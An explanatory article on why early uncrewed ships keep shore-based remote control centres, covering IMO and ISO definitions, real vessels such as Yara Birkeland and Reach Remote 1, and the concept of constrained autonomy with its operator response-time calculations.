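# Why early uncrewed ships keep remote control centres: constrained versus full autonomy

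## What are uncrewed ships and remote control centres?

An uncrewed ship sails with nobody on board to run it. Automation, people ashore, or both steer it. The people ashore work in a remote control centre (RCC), also called a remote operations centre or a shore control centre. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, uses the wider term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for any ship that can operate to some degree without human interaction. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), few ships yet sail without a crew or under remote operation, but the number of successful trials is growing.

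Nearly all designs keep operators ashore, even where the automation could run the ship for days. The ship sails itself within known limits and alerts an operator before it reaches them. Engineers call this constrained autonomy. Under full autonomy, the ship would never need an operator.

### Uncrewed, remotely controlled, autonomous

In everyday speech, people use "uncrewed", "remotely controlled" and "autonomous" interchangeably, but the terms describe different things: whether there is a crew aboard, where the person in control sits, and whether the ship needs a person in control at all. Rødseth (2021), in *Constrained Autonomy for a Better Human–Automation Interface*, gives the example of L/P Odyssey, a floating platform for launching rockets. It was in effect an uncrewed ship during launches because it was controlled remotely, not because it was autonomous. A ship with a full crew can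 also be autonomous for a few hours. Rødseth and Wennersberg (2023), in *A Criticism of Proposed Levels of Autonomy for MASS*, imagine a ship with a good long-range radar crossing open ocean at night in fair weather, while the automation keeps watch and the whole crew sleeps.

*Ships and marine technology* (2022), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary ISO/TS 23860, uses "unmanned" only for a ship with no humans on board. An "uncrewed" ship has no crew but may carry passengers, as a small automated ferry might. For a cargo ship with no passengers, the two words mean the same thing.

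ISO distinguishes "autonomous" from "automatic", though most people hear the first as a stronger word for the second. It uses "automatic" for a "process or equipment that, under specified conditions, can function without human control". A process or piece of equipment is autonomous if, under certain conditions, it is "designed and verified to be controlled by automation, without human assistance". The machinery may do exactly the same thing in both cases, but if it is autonomous, somebody has designed and checked it well enough for people to stop attending to it.

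Rødseth and Wennersberg use an ordinary autopilot, which holds a ship on a set course, to show the difference between automatic and autonomous. On an empty sea, where the operator knows there is nothing to hit for a sufficient time ahead, the autopilot is autonomous with respect to safe sailing. Among other ships it is only automatic, because it will hold its course straight into an obstacle, so a person has to keep judging whether that course is safe. If it is connected to an anti-collision radar that alerts the operator well before any danger can arise, the autopilot is autonomous in the same crowded water until the alert sounds.

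Autonomy therefore belongs to a particular process under particular conditions, which is why ISO advises against using the word on its own. It also has no degrees for a given process and set of conditions, because people either can safely leave the automation to work unattended or cannot. Rødseth and Wennersberg admit that some ambiguity remains, since in the empty-sea case a person must first have judged that the sea is empty. Others avoid the word. SAE, the American engineering society whose levels of driving automation are standard for cars, uses only the term "driving automation", and the commission that regulates navigation on the Rhine uses "automated navigation".

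### IMO's four degrees

Most published schemes nevertheless grade autonomy on a scale. Among the classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, Lloyd's Register has proposed seven levels and the Norwegian society DNV five. The best-known scale, IMO's, has four degrees. IMO created it for a "regulatory scoping exercise" that began in 2018, a review of how its existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships.

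| Degree | How the ship is controlled | Seafarers on board |
|---|---|---|
| One | Seafarers operate it with automated processes and decision support; some operations may at times run unsupervised | Yes, ready to take control |
| Two | People control it from another location | Yes, available to take control |
| Three | People control it from another location | No |
| Four | The ship's operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself | Not stated |

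The numbered degrees combine two measures: how automated the ship is and where the people operating it are. Between degrees two and three, the only change is that the seafarers move ashore. Between three and four, the automation changes, and the scale no longer specifies where anyone is. A higher number therefore need not mean a more autonomous ship. A degree-three ship might have hardly any automation, with an operator ashore controlling the rudder manually, while a degree-one ship might steer itself for hours. The scale also has no single degree for the ship most designers have in mind, which sails itself in open water and passes control to an operator ashore when conditions get harder. That ship would move back and forth between degrees three and four on a single voyage.

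Rødseth and Wennersberg would define a ship's autonomy without regard to where its crew is. In their view, moving the operator from the bridge to an office ashore changes how long a person needs to step in, but not what the automation can be trusted to do.

IMO has since separated the two questions. In May 2026 it adopted a MASS Code, a non-mandatory set of safety rules for cargo ships, whose text is in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026). Under the Code, a ship is a MASS if autonomous or remotely operated technology supplements or replaces work that people on board would otherwise do. More automation alone does not meet this definition, but a fully crewed ship can meet it because of a single function. Instead of assigning the ship a degree, the owner describes its "modes of operation". The description covers which functions are autonomous or remotely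 operated, which person or software performs each, who supervises, and, as a separate item, whether they are on board or ashore. The mode may change from one phase of a voyage to the next.

### What is in a remote control centre

ISO's definition of an RCC is broad: any site remote from the ship that can control some or all of its processes. It may consist of several rooms in different places. (ISO also warns that sailors already use the initials RCC for a rescue coordination centre.)

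The most detailed early design came from MUNIN, a European research project on an unmanned bulk carrier. Rødseth (2014), in *Control centre for unmanned ships*, describes a centre for 100 ships, with each operator watching six. Every group of five operators, covering thirty ships, also has a supervisor, a relief operator with a separate workstation, an engineer, a captain and a "situation room" for working through problems. According to MUNIN's *Final Report Summary*, the operator's screen in the prototype showed 145 items of information in nine groups. When watching was not enough, staff could move to a "remote bridge" with much the same equipment as an ordinary ship's bridge.

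These staffing figures were assumed rather than measured. They depended on a further assumption that a ship would need unplanned help only once in 1,000 hours, which is about one unplanned call a week for a desk with six ships.

Communication between ship and shore depends on how the voyage is going. In Rødseth's account of the MUNIN scheme, the ship normally follows a preset voyage plan and sends periodic reports, which the centre monitors. If a foreseeable problem arises, such as another vessel in the way, the ship adapts the plan itself and involves the centre where necessary. In a special situation, the operator overrides the automation and steers the ship over a direct link. If the link fails, the ship has to keep itself safe for as long as it can while the centre plans its recovery.

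The MASS Code sets general expectations for remote control centres without prescribing a layout. IMO asks for premises secured against intruders, reliable communications, enough qualified staff, and tamper-proof data storage similar to a ship's voyage data recorder. A centre's breakdown should not put any ship at intolerable risk. Operators should be able to see the state of the link, which systems they can control, and whether the ship is still within the conditions it was designed for. Only one place may have control at a time, and both the centre and the ship should display which place that is. Otherwise, two people could steer the same ship, each unaware of the other, which could be more dangerous than having no one steer it.

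A centre also has to make up for what its staff can no longer feel. An officer on a bridge notices the roll of the hull or a change in the engine's vibration without looking at an instrument. Rødseth listed this "loss of ship senses" among the problems of designing a control centre, along with too much information. More recent work still focuses on this problem. Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* describes a workstation that researchers at the Norwegian university NTNU developed over seven rounds of design to make operators feel connected to a distant vessel.

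### Four ways to act from ashore

An operator can control a ship remotely with much less intervention than steering it by joystick. ISO distinguishes four operator control modes.

- **Monitoring.** The operator watches and does nothing to influence the processes the ship depends on. Turning a camera or checking the trend of an engine temperature counts as monitoring.
- **Strategic control.** The operator issues instructions to a whole fleet, which the automation on each ship then applies. ISO compares these to the standing orders that a ship's master (its captain) gives on a conventional ship.
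- **Tactical control.** The operator changes what the automation is aiming for and lets it work out the rest. An example is to increase the minimum distance at which the ship may pass other vessels, or to name a new port of destination.
- **Direct control.** The operator sets a specific function or parameter, for instance by moving a waypoint (a point on the planned route) or by overriding the choice of which generator stands by.

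Under these definitions, direct control includes much besides steering by hand. MUNIN's operators could slightly adjust a waypoint or take over completely from the remote bridge, and both would count as direct control.

Some scales of autonomy are lists of operator roles, ranging from moving the levers to only being able to veto what the automation proposes. Rødseth and Wennersberg object to calling these levels of autonomy, because a person who must approve or veto each action is still in control. The exception is monitoring, which is compatible with autonomy because someone may watch a ship that does not need watching at the time.

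### More than steering

Public discussion concentrates on navigation, which is arguably the hardest process to automate because it involves other ships, most of which have crews. But MUNIN noted that seafarers also spend much of their time on maintenance, and that many systems on board need frequent human attention to run reliably. An uncrewed engine room has to run for weeks without that attention. MUNIN's design therefore included three diesel generators, and a pump jet that could propel the ship if its single main engine failed.

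Stability is another such process. It depends on how the ship's cargo and ballast water are distributed and on the waves the ship meets, and on a conventional ship the officers monitor it. The MASS Code calls for a system that assesses stability continuously, warns of approaching problems and suggests a remedy. IMO also wants that system to allow supervision by a human operator or by a separate function that can detect when it is failing.

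A ship's crew does many things that nobody thinks of as functions. For example, when a fire alarm rings on an ordinary ship, a seafarer can go and look. With nobody aboard, the equipment has to detect the fire, confirm it by independent means, locate it and inform the people at the control station. The Code also has chapters on cargo, anchoring, mooring and rescue at sea.

These processes need not all become autonomous at the same time. Rødseth and Wennersberg suggest that fire protection may have to be autonomous for the entire voyage, while navigation is autonomous only where the anti-collision system can reliably alert an operator in time. Different centres might control different processes on one ship. Calling a whole ship autonomous is therefore shorthand, and usually refers to its steering.

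### Where the idea came from

Japan studied the remote control of ships from 1982 to 1988 in the "Highly reliable intelligent ship" project. L/P Odyssey operated in international waters from 1999 to 2014 and was controlled remotely during its launches. Rødseth counts MUNIN, which ran from 2012 to 2015, as the first large-scale study of uncrewed and autonomous merchant ships. Its eight research and industrial partners had 2.9 million euros of funding. They chose a dry bulk carrier because it makes long, uninterrupted ocean passages with undemanding cargo, and they kept a crew aboard for departure and approach. Their prototypes ran mostly in simulators. The partners recalled that the idea had seemed "fairly exotic" at the outset and that they had expected more public hostility than they met. In 2017 the Norwegian fertiliser company Yara announced a real ship, the electric container vessel Yara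 Birkeland. Early plans called for it to be in operation by 2020, but by 2021 the date for sailing autonomously and without a crew had moved to 2022.

MUNIN's designers included a continuously staffed shore control centre in their concept before the project started. A decade later, *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same premise, that automation moves the crew from ship to shore, where people still have to monitor the ships and sometimes control them. Yet much of the appeal of automating the work was removing people from it, so why keep anyone ashore to watch a ship if it can sail itself across an ocean?

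## How are the first uncrewed ships supervised in practice?

The cargo ships best known as autonomous still sail with people on the bridge. The vessels that sail with nobody aboard are much smaller, and operators ashore mostly run them by remote control. None of the best-documented ships yet works as designers envision, sailing itself with nobody aboard and alerting an operator ashore only when necessary.

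### Yara Birkeland

Yara Birkeland carries containers of fertiliser from Yara's plant at Porsgrunn, in southern Norway, to the deep-sea port at Brevik, about an hour away. It holds 120 standard containers. Yara says the ship had made 175 voyages by the spring of 2024, two years after entering service.

In March 2023 the ship sailed from the plant to Brevik autonomously, under human supervision. By 2024 it could leave the quay, make the crossing and dock by itself while a navigator on board watched. Under ISO's definitions, such a crossing is automatic, not yet autonomous. The least advanced part of the system was the software meant to choose a course around other vessels, obstacles and bad weather, which might one day relieve the navigator. Yara was only about to start testing it in 2024.

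Kongsberg, the Norwegian technology company that supplied the automation, wrote in 2024 that robot arms tie up and release the ship autonomously. At about the same time, Yara, the ship's owner, wrote that the crew still moored it by hand and that the arms were being tested. Yara's account probably better describes normal operation.

The date for sailing without a crew has moved repeatedly, and from 2020 onwards it stayed about two years away. When Kongsberg presented the project in 2017, the ship was to start with a crew in 2018, move to remote operation in 2019 and be capable of fully autonomous operation from 2020. By 2020, when the pandemic halted the project, the date had already slipped to 2022, as Maritime Business World reported. In November 2021 Kongsberg announced two years of testing, to end with the ship's certification as autonomous. Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat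 med besætning* ("Yara Birkeland still sails with a crew") reported that nearly a year and a half after the ship entered service, the project manager was hoping for autonomy within another two years. In 2024 Yara expected to be close to finishing the trial by early 2026.

The ship still had a bridge team in early 2026, though its crew had shrunk from five people at the start to three by 2024. The plan was to go down to two once the ship's technician moved ashore. Neither company appears to have published a crew number since.

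Knut Midtsian, who manages the project's interfaces for Yara, blames the delays on both the technology and the rules. Robust technical solutions took longer to develop than Yara had expected, and there were no regulations for such a ship when it was built. Yara therefore had to produce a working system and document its reliability before asking the authorities to approve it. An-Magritt Ryste, a director at Kongsberg Maritime, speaking to Ship Technology in 2024, blamed the delays mainly on a conservative industry and was unwilling to blame regulators for all of them.

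### One centre for three cargo ships

Two more ships with the same technology, the electric cargo ships Marit and Therese, cross the Oslofjord for ASKO, a Norwegian food wholesaler. They are intended to make the crossing with nobody aboard. A Kongsberg engineer told Ship Technology in 2024 that the crew on an ASKO ship had fallen from six to three in about eighteen months. Krogness reports in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner* that in July 2026 Marit still had two people aboard, who could take control if necessary, while the ship awaited final approval.

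Staff at a single remote control centre in the coastal town of Horten monitor the two ASKO ships and Yara Birkeland. They deal with technical problems, send engineers out to the ships and can take over control remotely. The centre belongs to Massterly, Kongsberg's joint venture with the shipping group Wilhelmsen.

Their regular work, however, has so far been with machinery. Massterly's current project is called Chief-to-Shore, after the chief engineer, who is responsible for a ship's engines and technical systems. In Kongsberg's announcement of the trial, a company executive explained that Kongsberg began with this job because much of it already consists of watching automated systems, which one person could do for three ships instead of one. The navigator is to move ashore next, then the master, and only then would nobody be left on board.

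Massterly has expanded its remote supervision one ship at a time, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. In July 2025 it received approval to run the shore-based role for one ship, in October it expanded to two ships per operator, and in February 2026 it began a trial with three. On the first three-ship shift, technician Kenneth Vestly worked in Horten with alarms, camera feeds and drawings of the ships' layout, and coordinated with the bridge teams on all three ships. He said that good tools help, but that dialogue with the crew is what makes the arrangement work.

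MUNIN's plan assigned six empty ships to each operator. The technician at Horten watches the machinery of three ships, each with people on the bridge who are navigating and can answer questions about what they see or hear. Navigating three empty ships through traffic from shore would be a different job, so the Horten trial provides little evidence about how many ships one person could manage that way. It is also unclear whether three ships per operator has become routine. Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), the programme for a talk in June 2026, still describes the three-ship step as a trial that had "commenced".

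Massterly also makes sure that the people monitoring the ships know them first-hand. In its job advertisement, *AUTONOMOUS SHIPPING*, it asks technicians to alternate between the ship and the centre during the testing phase, then move ashore permanently. The first shore staff will therefore know what the engine room normally sounds like, but their successors may not unless Massterly keeps sending people to sea.

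### Ferries across the fjords

Automation is already routine on some Norwegian ferries. Ship Technology reported in 2024 that Kongsberg's system had made more than 20,000 fully automated crossings between Flakk and Rørvik, including docking. The customer for another route, between Lavik and Oppedal, wants to go further and have ferries run without anyone touching the controls.

The Norwegian Public Roads Administration, which buys the ferry service, planned for highly automated ferries there from the autumn of 2026, with seafarers watching from land. Safety researchers set out the contract terms in a Tu.no opinion piece, *Griper kapteinen inn når en selvkjørende ferge feiler?* ("Does the captain step in when a self-driving ferry fails?"). The ferry company has to log every human intervention in the automation. From 2027, the ferries must complete at least 10 per cent of departures, and five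 consecutive days, without intervention. By 2034 the requirements rise to 80 per cent of departures and twenty consecutive days. If the company falls too far short, it loses 12 million kroner. This deduction grows each year and could total 240 million kroner over the contract.

These are ambitious terms, but they also show how much human help the buyer expects the ferries to need. The 10 per cent requirement for 2027 allows someone to intervene on nine departures out of ten, and the 2034 requirement still allows it on one in five. If each crossing took an hour, one intervention every five departures would mean one every five hours at sea, whereas MUNIN assumed one every 1,000 hours. The comparison is rough, because a ferry docks constantly while MUNIN's bulk carrier was crossing an ocean, and because the contract sets a minimum that a good system might beat easily. Some interventions will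 also be voluntary, for instance when a captain wants to stay in practice.

The researchers' objection is that the log counts those too. They do not doubt that a captain would act in obvious danger, whatever it cost. They worry about the doubtful cases, in which a person has only a vague sense that something is wrong and knows that stepping in will count against the company. (The seafarers whom NTNU researchers surveyed also wanted to keep the ability to override the automation, according to Norwegian SciTech News' *Here’s why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships*.)

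The terms don't specify where the supervisor is. The researchers refer to both captains and control-room operators, and a ferry would meet the target whether its bridge was empty or its crew sat there all day without touching anything. The percentages measure how well the automation performs, not when or whether the crew goes ashore.

### Survey vessels with nobody aboard

Reach Remote 1 sails with no one aboard. It belongs to Reach Subsea, a Norwegian company that inspects pipelines and surveys the seabed for oil and gas producers. The vessel is just under 24 metres long, and its main job is to carry and power a remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an underwater robot on a cable. It lowers the ROV through an opening in its hull. According to The Naval Architect's *REACH for a remote-controlled future* (2025), the robot can work 2,000 metres down, and the vessel and robot can stay at sea for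 30 days.

Reach Subsea also withdrew people from around the vessel in stages. When the vessel started work in April 2025, a crewed vessel accompanied it so that, in the words of the company's chief operating officer, "human eyes" could observe. In October, the Norwegian Maritime Authority allowed it to work without this escort, as Reach Subsea's *Reach Remote 1* (2025) announced, and on 11 October it left alone for a gas field that Shell operates. Four months later, it exchanged its temporary permission for a full trading certificate, according to Reach Subsea's *Strategic inspection contract awarded with Reach Remote fully certified* (2026). The company first had to convince the authorities that it had at least as much control as on a crewed vessel, Bjørg Mathisen Døving, one of its vice-presidents, told Fenstad (2026) in *Reach måtte bevise at de hadde kontroll uten folk om bord* ("Reach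 had to prove it had control without people on board").

This is regular paid work rather than a demonstration. The February announcement included a contract to inspect about 3,500 kilometres of pipeline between Norway and its neighbours, using Reach Remote 1 and, where necessary, a robot from a crewed ship. The following month, *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (Marine Technology News, 2026) reported further work for the energy company Equinor, enough to fill most of Reach Remote 1's second and third quarters. A sister vessel, Reach Remote 2, began work off Australia in December 2025 and, according to Kongsberg, has since completed a 26-day remote operation.

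Baird Maritime's *Reach Subsea reports weak first quarter results on low utilisation* puts the experience so far at more than 600 days of operation. That total must include trials or days with an escort alongside. Reach Remote 1 first sailed without its escort about 230 days before the end of May 2026, when the figure was already public, and Reach Remote 2 could have added about 180 days, for a total of about 410.

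Reach Subsea describes these operations as remotely controlled and has published little about what the vessel does by itself. Kongsberg planned for Massterly to control Reach Remote 1 from Horten. Under the staffing plan in Kongsberg's *UT 5208 Reach*, one captain would eventually control several vessels, while other operators monitored their machinery and electrical systems. The pilots of the underwater robot also work remotely. Reach Subsea does not appear to have said how many people are on duty for each vessel, so outsiders cannot tell how close it is to that plan.

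Døving would like to spread control of the robots over several regional centres, each working in its own daytime, so that nobody has a night shift. This would change the hours of supervision but not reduce the amount. The link to shore also has problems, some of them hard to foresee. For example, seagulls nested on the vessel's satellite antennas and occasionally interrupted the connection.

Other survey companies describe much the same arrangement, with qualified seafarers working from shore. OMS Group, which surveys routes for undersea cables, opened a centre in Singapore in September 2026 for its long-range uncrewed vessels. The pilots hold master mariner certificates, which qualify them to command ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* (2026), and they keep a continuous watch. JPT reported that DeepOcean, another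 offshore company, planned to put the maritime crew of its USV Challenger in the same room near Haugesund as the operators of the vessel's underwater robot.

Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet* describes an industry starting to move from one operator per vessel to one operator for several, with the operator's work eventually shifting towards intervening when necessary. Ocean Infinity, a marine survey company, is perhaps further along. In its coastal surveillance work in the Middle East, one onshore centre can oversee several vessels at once. The company says "Uncrewed doesn't mean unattended" in MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*.

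### What exists only as a demonstration

Trials have included a ship that sails itself and alerts operators when it needs help. In June 2026 the European research project SEAMLESS demonstrated an autonomous voyage monitored by remote operators, according to SINTEF's *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* (2026). In the system Krogness describes, the crew ashore see only the most critical information about each of several ships while all is well. If one ship runs into difficulty, the system alerts them and switches their screens to the fuller picture that operators of Reach Remote 1 now have at all times. If several ships need help at once, another crew takes over some of them.

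In the same month, the 135-metre container vessel Letitia undocked by itself in the Port of Rotterdam, sailed through ordinary traffic, avoiding other vessels where necessary, and docked at another terminal. Letitia is an inland vessel already in commercial use and can carry five times as many containers as Yara Birkeland. The trip may be the most impressive display of steering in the recent trials, but it provides little evidence about removing the crew. According to The Maritime Executive's *Rotterdam Demonstration Marks Milestone in Autonomous Inland Shipping*, the companies involved intend to sell parts of the system as assistance for skippers, who remain responsible and can intervene at any moment.

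### Small drones and naval craft

Small, slow, cheap vessels are the most likely candidates for sailing without a person continuously in charge. A drone of a few hundred kilograms that drifts while measuring sea temperature would do little harm to a cargo ship, and its owner can replace it, so a few hours without contact are an inconvenience. For a ferry full of passengers, or for the ships around it, the same few hours could be a disaster. A small drone's survival on its own is therefore weak evidence that a merchant ship could safely do the same, even with the same software.

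Owners of uncrewed craft often still choose to monitor them, at least where data or customers are at stake. In June 2026, ACUA Ocean's vessel Pioneer spent more than 100 hours off Plymouth carrying surveillance and seabed-mapping equipment, without anyone touching it. But staff at the company's Plymouth centre monitored and controlled it throughout, according to MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026). The trial tested the machinery for five days without physical help, but did not show whether the vessel could have operated that long without remote operators.

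Uncrewed naval craft are no longer all small. *Unmanned Vessels Proliferate in today's "Hybrid Navy Extravaganza"* (Laursen, 2026) describes new American models ranging from Saronic's 40-foot Mirage to Saildrone's Spectre, which is 52 metres long, weighs 250 tonnes and can reach 30 knots. Yara Birkeland can carry more than twelve times Spectre's weight but has half the top speed. Collision energy rises with the square of speed, so Spectre at top speed would hit with roughly a third of the energy of a loaded Yara Birkeland at top speed, not counting the weight of the cargo ship's hull. Spectre should therefore be grouped with merchant ships when judging the damage it could do.

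Uncrewed naval vessels differ from merchant ships in who bears the loss. A navy may decide that a mission is worth risking an empty vessel, and it can send that vessel to waters where there is little to hit. A shipping company carries other people's goods on busy routes, and a single accident could wipe out its margin. The size and speed of naval vessels do not show how closely a navy supervises them, which one would need to know before treating them as a precedent for unsupervised merchant ships.

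### The cases compared

In all the civilian cases, somebody can take control at any time. On the ships with the most ambitious automation, that person is on board, and the centre ashore provides additional monitoring. When no crew is aboard, people ashore are routinely in charge of the ship. So far, owners have reduced either the crew's presence or its control of the ship, but not both at once.

| Vessel | People aboard | Who supervises, and how | What the automation does | Status |
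|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yara Birkeland | Three in 2024; a bridge team in February 2026; no later number published | Crew oversee the voyage; Massterly in Horten watches the machinery | Leaves the quay, crosses and docks | Regular service; autonomy trial due to be nearly complete by early 2026 |
| Marit and Therese (ASKO) | Two on Marit in July 2026 | Crew can take control; Massterly in Horten watches the machinery | Intended for the whole crossing | In use with a crew; Marit was awaiting final approval in July 2026 |
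| Lavik–Oppedal ferries | Not specified in the published terms | Seafarers watch from land; the company logs each intervention | At least 10% of departures without intervention from 2027, 80% by 2034 | Planned from autumn 2026 |
| Reach Remote 1 | Nobody | Operators ashore control the vessel and its underwater robot; number per shift not published | Little published | Regular commercial work, without an escort since October 2025 |
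| Pioneer (ACUA Ocean) | Nobody | Staff in Plymouth monitor and control it | Not specified | Five-day demonstration, June 2026 |
| Letitia | A skipper, who stays responsible | The skipper can intervene at any moment | Undocks, sails through traffic and docks | Demonstration, June 2026 |

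## What does constrained autonomy mean?

Under constrained autonomy, the automation runs the ship alone only while it can guarantee an operator enough warning to take over. Nobody has to watch the ship during that time. The concept comes mainly from Ørnulf Jan Rødseth, long at the Norwegian research institute SINTEF Ocean, and his colleagues, who developed it in papers from 2017 onwards.

### Known and unknown limits

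The earliest versions of constrained autonomy limited what the ship was allowed to do. It could navigate by itself up to, for example, a maximum speed or a maximum distance from its planned track. If it had to stray further to avoid another vessel, it had to call an operator, who could relax the limits or steer until the ship was back within them. Designers would then have to automate only the responses to standard problems, not complex ones.

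*Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* (Rødseth, 2018) shifted attention to what the automation can cope with. It sets out five degrees of automation, from an ordinary ship with an officer at the controls to a fully autonomous one. Its main argument is about two middle degrees, "partial autonomy" and "constrained autonomous", which may involve equally capable machinery. With partial autonomy, the operator doesn't know the limits of that capability and the system can't detect them. Designers program limits into a constrained autonomous system so that it can detect when it is about to exceed them and alert someone in time.

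This difference determines how many people the owner has to employ. Suppose two ships each need help once in 1,000 hours, the rate MUNIN assumed. If the first ship's automation cannot predict when it will need help, somebody has to watch it for all 1,000 hours. The second ship alerts its operator when it needs help, so the operator can look after other ships in the meantime. Six ships of the first kind would need six people on duty, nearly all of them idle at any given time, while six of the second kind would need only one person under MUNIN's plan.

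Better automation would not solve the first owner's problem. If the ship needed help only once in 10,000 hours, but without warning, the operator would have less to do but would still have to watch it for the whole shift. On a calm crossing with little traffic, the operator might step away for a few minutes, but would have to judge whether this was safe and could not take on a second ship. Rødseth therefore concluded that partial autonomy generally saves no more staff than simpler automation, and that designers should usually avoid it.

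*Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* (Fjørtoft and Rødseth, 2020) divides the situations a ship may meet into those the automation can handle, those an operator must handle, and those the automation may or may not be able to solve. The unknown limits come from this third group. Such situations are typical of systems based on artificial intelligence, whose designers often cannot tell in advance whether the software will solve a particular case.

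Fjørtoft and Rødseth offer two ways to deal with such a situation. Designers can let the automation try for a fixed time, after which it must call an operator. Or they can assign the situation from the start to an operator, who supervises while the automation tries. Once designers have done this for every uncertain situation, they know how long the automation can be left alone in each, and the ship qualifies as constrained autonomous. This doesn't make the automation more capable, and it may reduce what the automation is formally assigned to do.

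### The two times

In 2018 Rødseth described the handover with one main time limit, the longest an operator could take to respond before the ship went into a fallback state, such as stopping. Fjørtoft and Rødseth then separated the time the operator needs from the time the automation can provide. *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope* (Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl, 2021) bases its whole classification of ship autonomy on these two times.

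The maximum response time, T_MR, is the longest an operator will need in a given situation to reach the controls, understand what is going on and be ready to act. The response deadline, T_DL, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe in the same situation without help. The ship may sail unattended only if

T_DL > T_MR.

Both are worst-case figures. If an operator usually responds in 20 seconds but sometimes takes 90, T_MR is 90 seconds. If the automation can probably manage for ten minutes but is guaranteed to manage for only two, T_DL is two minutes. Comparing averages would be misleading because an accident is most likely when a slow response coincides with a short deadline.

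T_MR depends on where the operator is and what they are doing. Fjørtoft and Rødseth suggested up to two minutes for someone in a remote control centre who is busy with another task, and up to ten minutes for someone asleep on board. A year later, Rødseth and colleagues estimated about one minute for someone awake and 20 minutes for a sleeping crew. In 2023, Rødseth and Wennersberg thought an operator ashore would very likely need less than a minute, partly because experiments with car drivers had indicated seven seconds might be enough. These figures are estimates based on conventional shipping and driving, not measurements of people supervising uncrewed ships.

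T_DL changes constantly with the traffic, the weather and the state of the machinery. To calculate it, Fjørtoft and Rødseth trace every chain of events that could lead from the ship's present state to a fallback. They add up the shortest time each step in a chain could take, and the smallest total is the deadline. If one chain could take the ship to a fallback in 100 plus 120 seconds and another in 300 plus 200, the deadline is 220 seconds. This calculation is impossible if a chain includes a situation that the automation may or may not be able to solve, because nobody can say how long the ship would be safe there, so these situations have to be removed first.

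Rødseth and colleagues point out that the method suits ships better than cars. Most merchant ships are slow and have room to manoeuvre, so a deadline of several minutes is realistic.

### A worked example

Suppose, for illustration, that an uncrewed ship doing 6 knots and another ship doing 12 knots are approaching each other head-on. The uncrewed ship's sensors detect the other ship 2 nautical miles away. The automation cannot resolve the encounter, and an operator will need 3 minutes to steer clear once ready to act.

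The ships approach each other at 18 knots, or one nautical mile every 200 seconds, so they would collide after 400 seconds. The manoeuvre takes the last 180 seconds, which leaves a T_DL of 220 seconds. An operator who needs one minute to get ready has 160 seconds to spare, while a sleeping crew who need 20 minutes would be ready about 13 minutes after the collision.

By the same calculation, the sensors on the ship with the sleeping crew would have to detect the other ship at a little more than 6.9 nautical miles. The crew need 1,200 seconds to respond and 180 to manoeuvre, and the ships would cover 6.9 nautical miles in those 1,380 seconds. According to *Learning to Swim*, the B ZERO project is aiming for a similar arrangement, with a bridge that needs no watch for eight hours while the crew remain on board. Throughout those eight hours, the ship's T_DL would have to stay longer than its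 crew's response time, perhaps 20 minutes, but it would not have to be eight hours.

The rule also has to hold when nothing is in sight, because another ship could appear at the edge of the sensors' range at any time. If the fastest vessel likely to appear does 12 knots, the uncrewed ship in the example can guarantee at most 220 seconds. If that vessel could do 30 knots, the closing speed doubles to 36 knots and T_DL falls to 20 seconds. Fog that halves the detection range has the same effect. Designers therefore have to state the visibility, traffic and other conditions under which a deadline holds.

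### Domains and modes

Engineers call the conditions under which automation is designed to work its operational design domain (ODD), a term from the car industry. If an unattended ship relies on its automation right up to the edge of the ODD, an operator has to take over the moment the ship crosses it. To give the operator time to respond, the ship has to stop relying on automation alone before it reaches that edge. Rødseth and Wennersberg use the term "constrained autonomy domain" for the smaller set of conditions within which the automation can control the ship and is guaranteed to alert an operator in time.

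In the worked example, T_DL reaches zero at a detection range of 0.9 nautical miles, because the 3-minute manoeuvre would have to begin at once. If detection range were all that mattered, this would be the edge of the ODD. If the operator needs a minute, the detection range must be more than 1.2 miles, so the constrained autonomy domain ends there. When fog is closing in, the automation has to call the operator before the range drops to 1.2 miles. For the sleeping crew, the domain ends at 6.9 miles. The conditions in which the ship may sail unattended therefore depend on who is on call, even with the same ship, software and sea.

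The operational envelope is larger than the ODD. It covers all the conditions that the automation and the operators together are designed to handle, and it specifies who is responsible for what. For instance, an operator might take the ship through traffic too dense for the automation. But the envelope is limited even with people helping, and Yara Birkeland and the ASKO ships are restricted to particular, fairly sheltered Norwegian waters. Outside the envelope, the ship has only fallback states. A handover within the envelope is planned, so an uncrewed ship that needs an operator ten times on a voyage may be working as intended.

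Rødseth and Wennersberg use these domains to derive three modes of cooperation between people and automation. They include full autonomy as a fourth mode for completeness, but consider it unlikely for merchant ships.

| Mode | Conditions | Who is in control | T_DL | What the operator must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator exclusive | Outside the ODD | Operator, perhaps with automated assistance | Zero | Stay at the controls |
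| Operator assisted | Inside the ODD, outside the constrained autonomy domain | Operator, while the automation steers | More than zero, but unknown | Watch continuously, leaving only briefly and at his or her own judgement |
| Constrained autonomous | Inside the constrained autonomy domain | Automation | Known, and longer than T_MR | Be available within T_MR |
| Full autonomy | All conditions of the voyage | Automation | Unlimited | Nothing |

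A ship would change modes during a voyage. It might leave port under an operator's exclusive control, then switch to the constrained autonomous mode in open water. As with the autopilot, the same software may hold the same course in the operator assisted and constrained autonomous modes, with only the operator's duties changing.

Rødseth's group changed its mind about how closely operators should watch a constrained autonomous ship. In 2021, Rødseth and colleagues expected most autonomous ships to sail under continuous supervision from a centre, and suggested that the modes could be merged into two for such ships. Two years later, Rødseth and Wennersberg wanted to avoid having one person continuously monitor a single ship where nothing happens most of the time. Only the later position could save staff. Braga and Fjørtoft (2025) report in *MASS operations in port calls* that the term is also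 used outside this group's papers, by the SEAMLESS project, where "constrained autonomous" means operation without continuous human supervision, one level above automatic operation.

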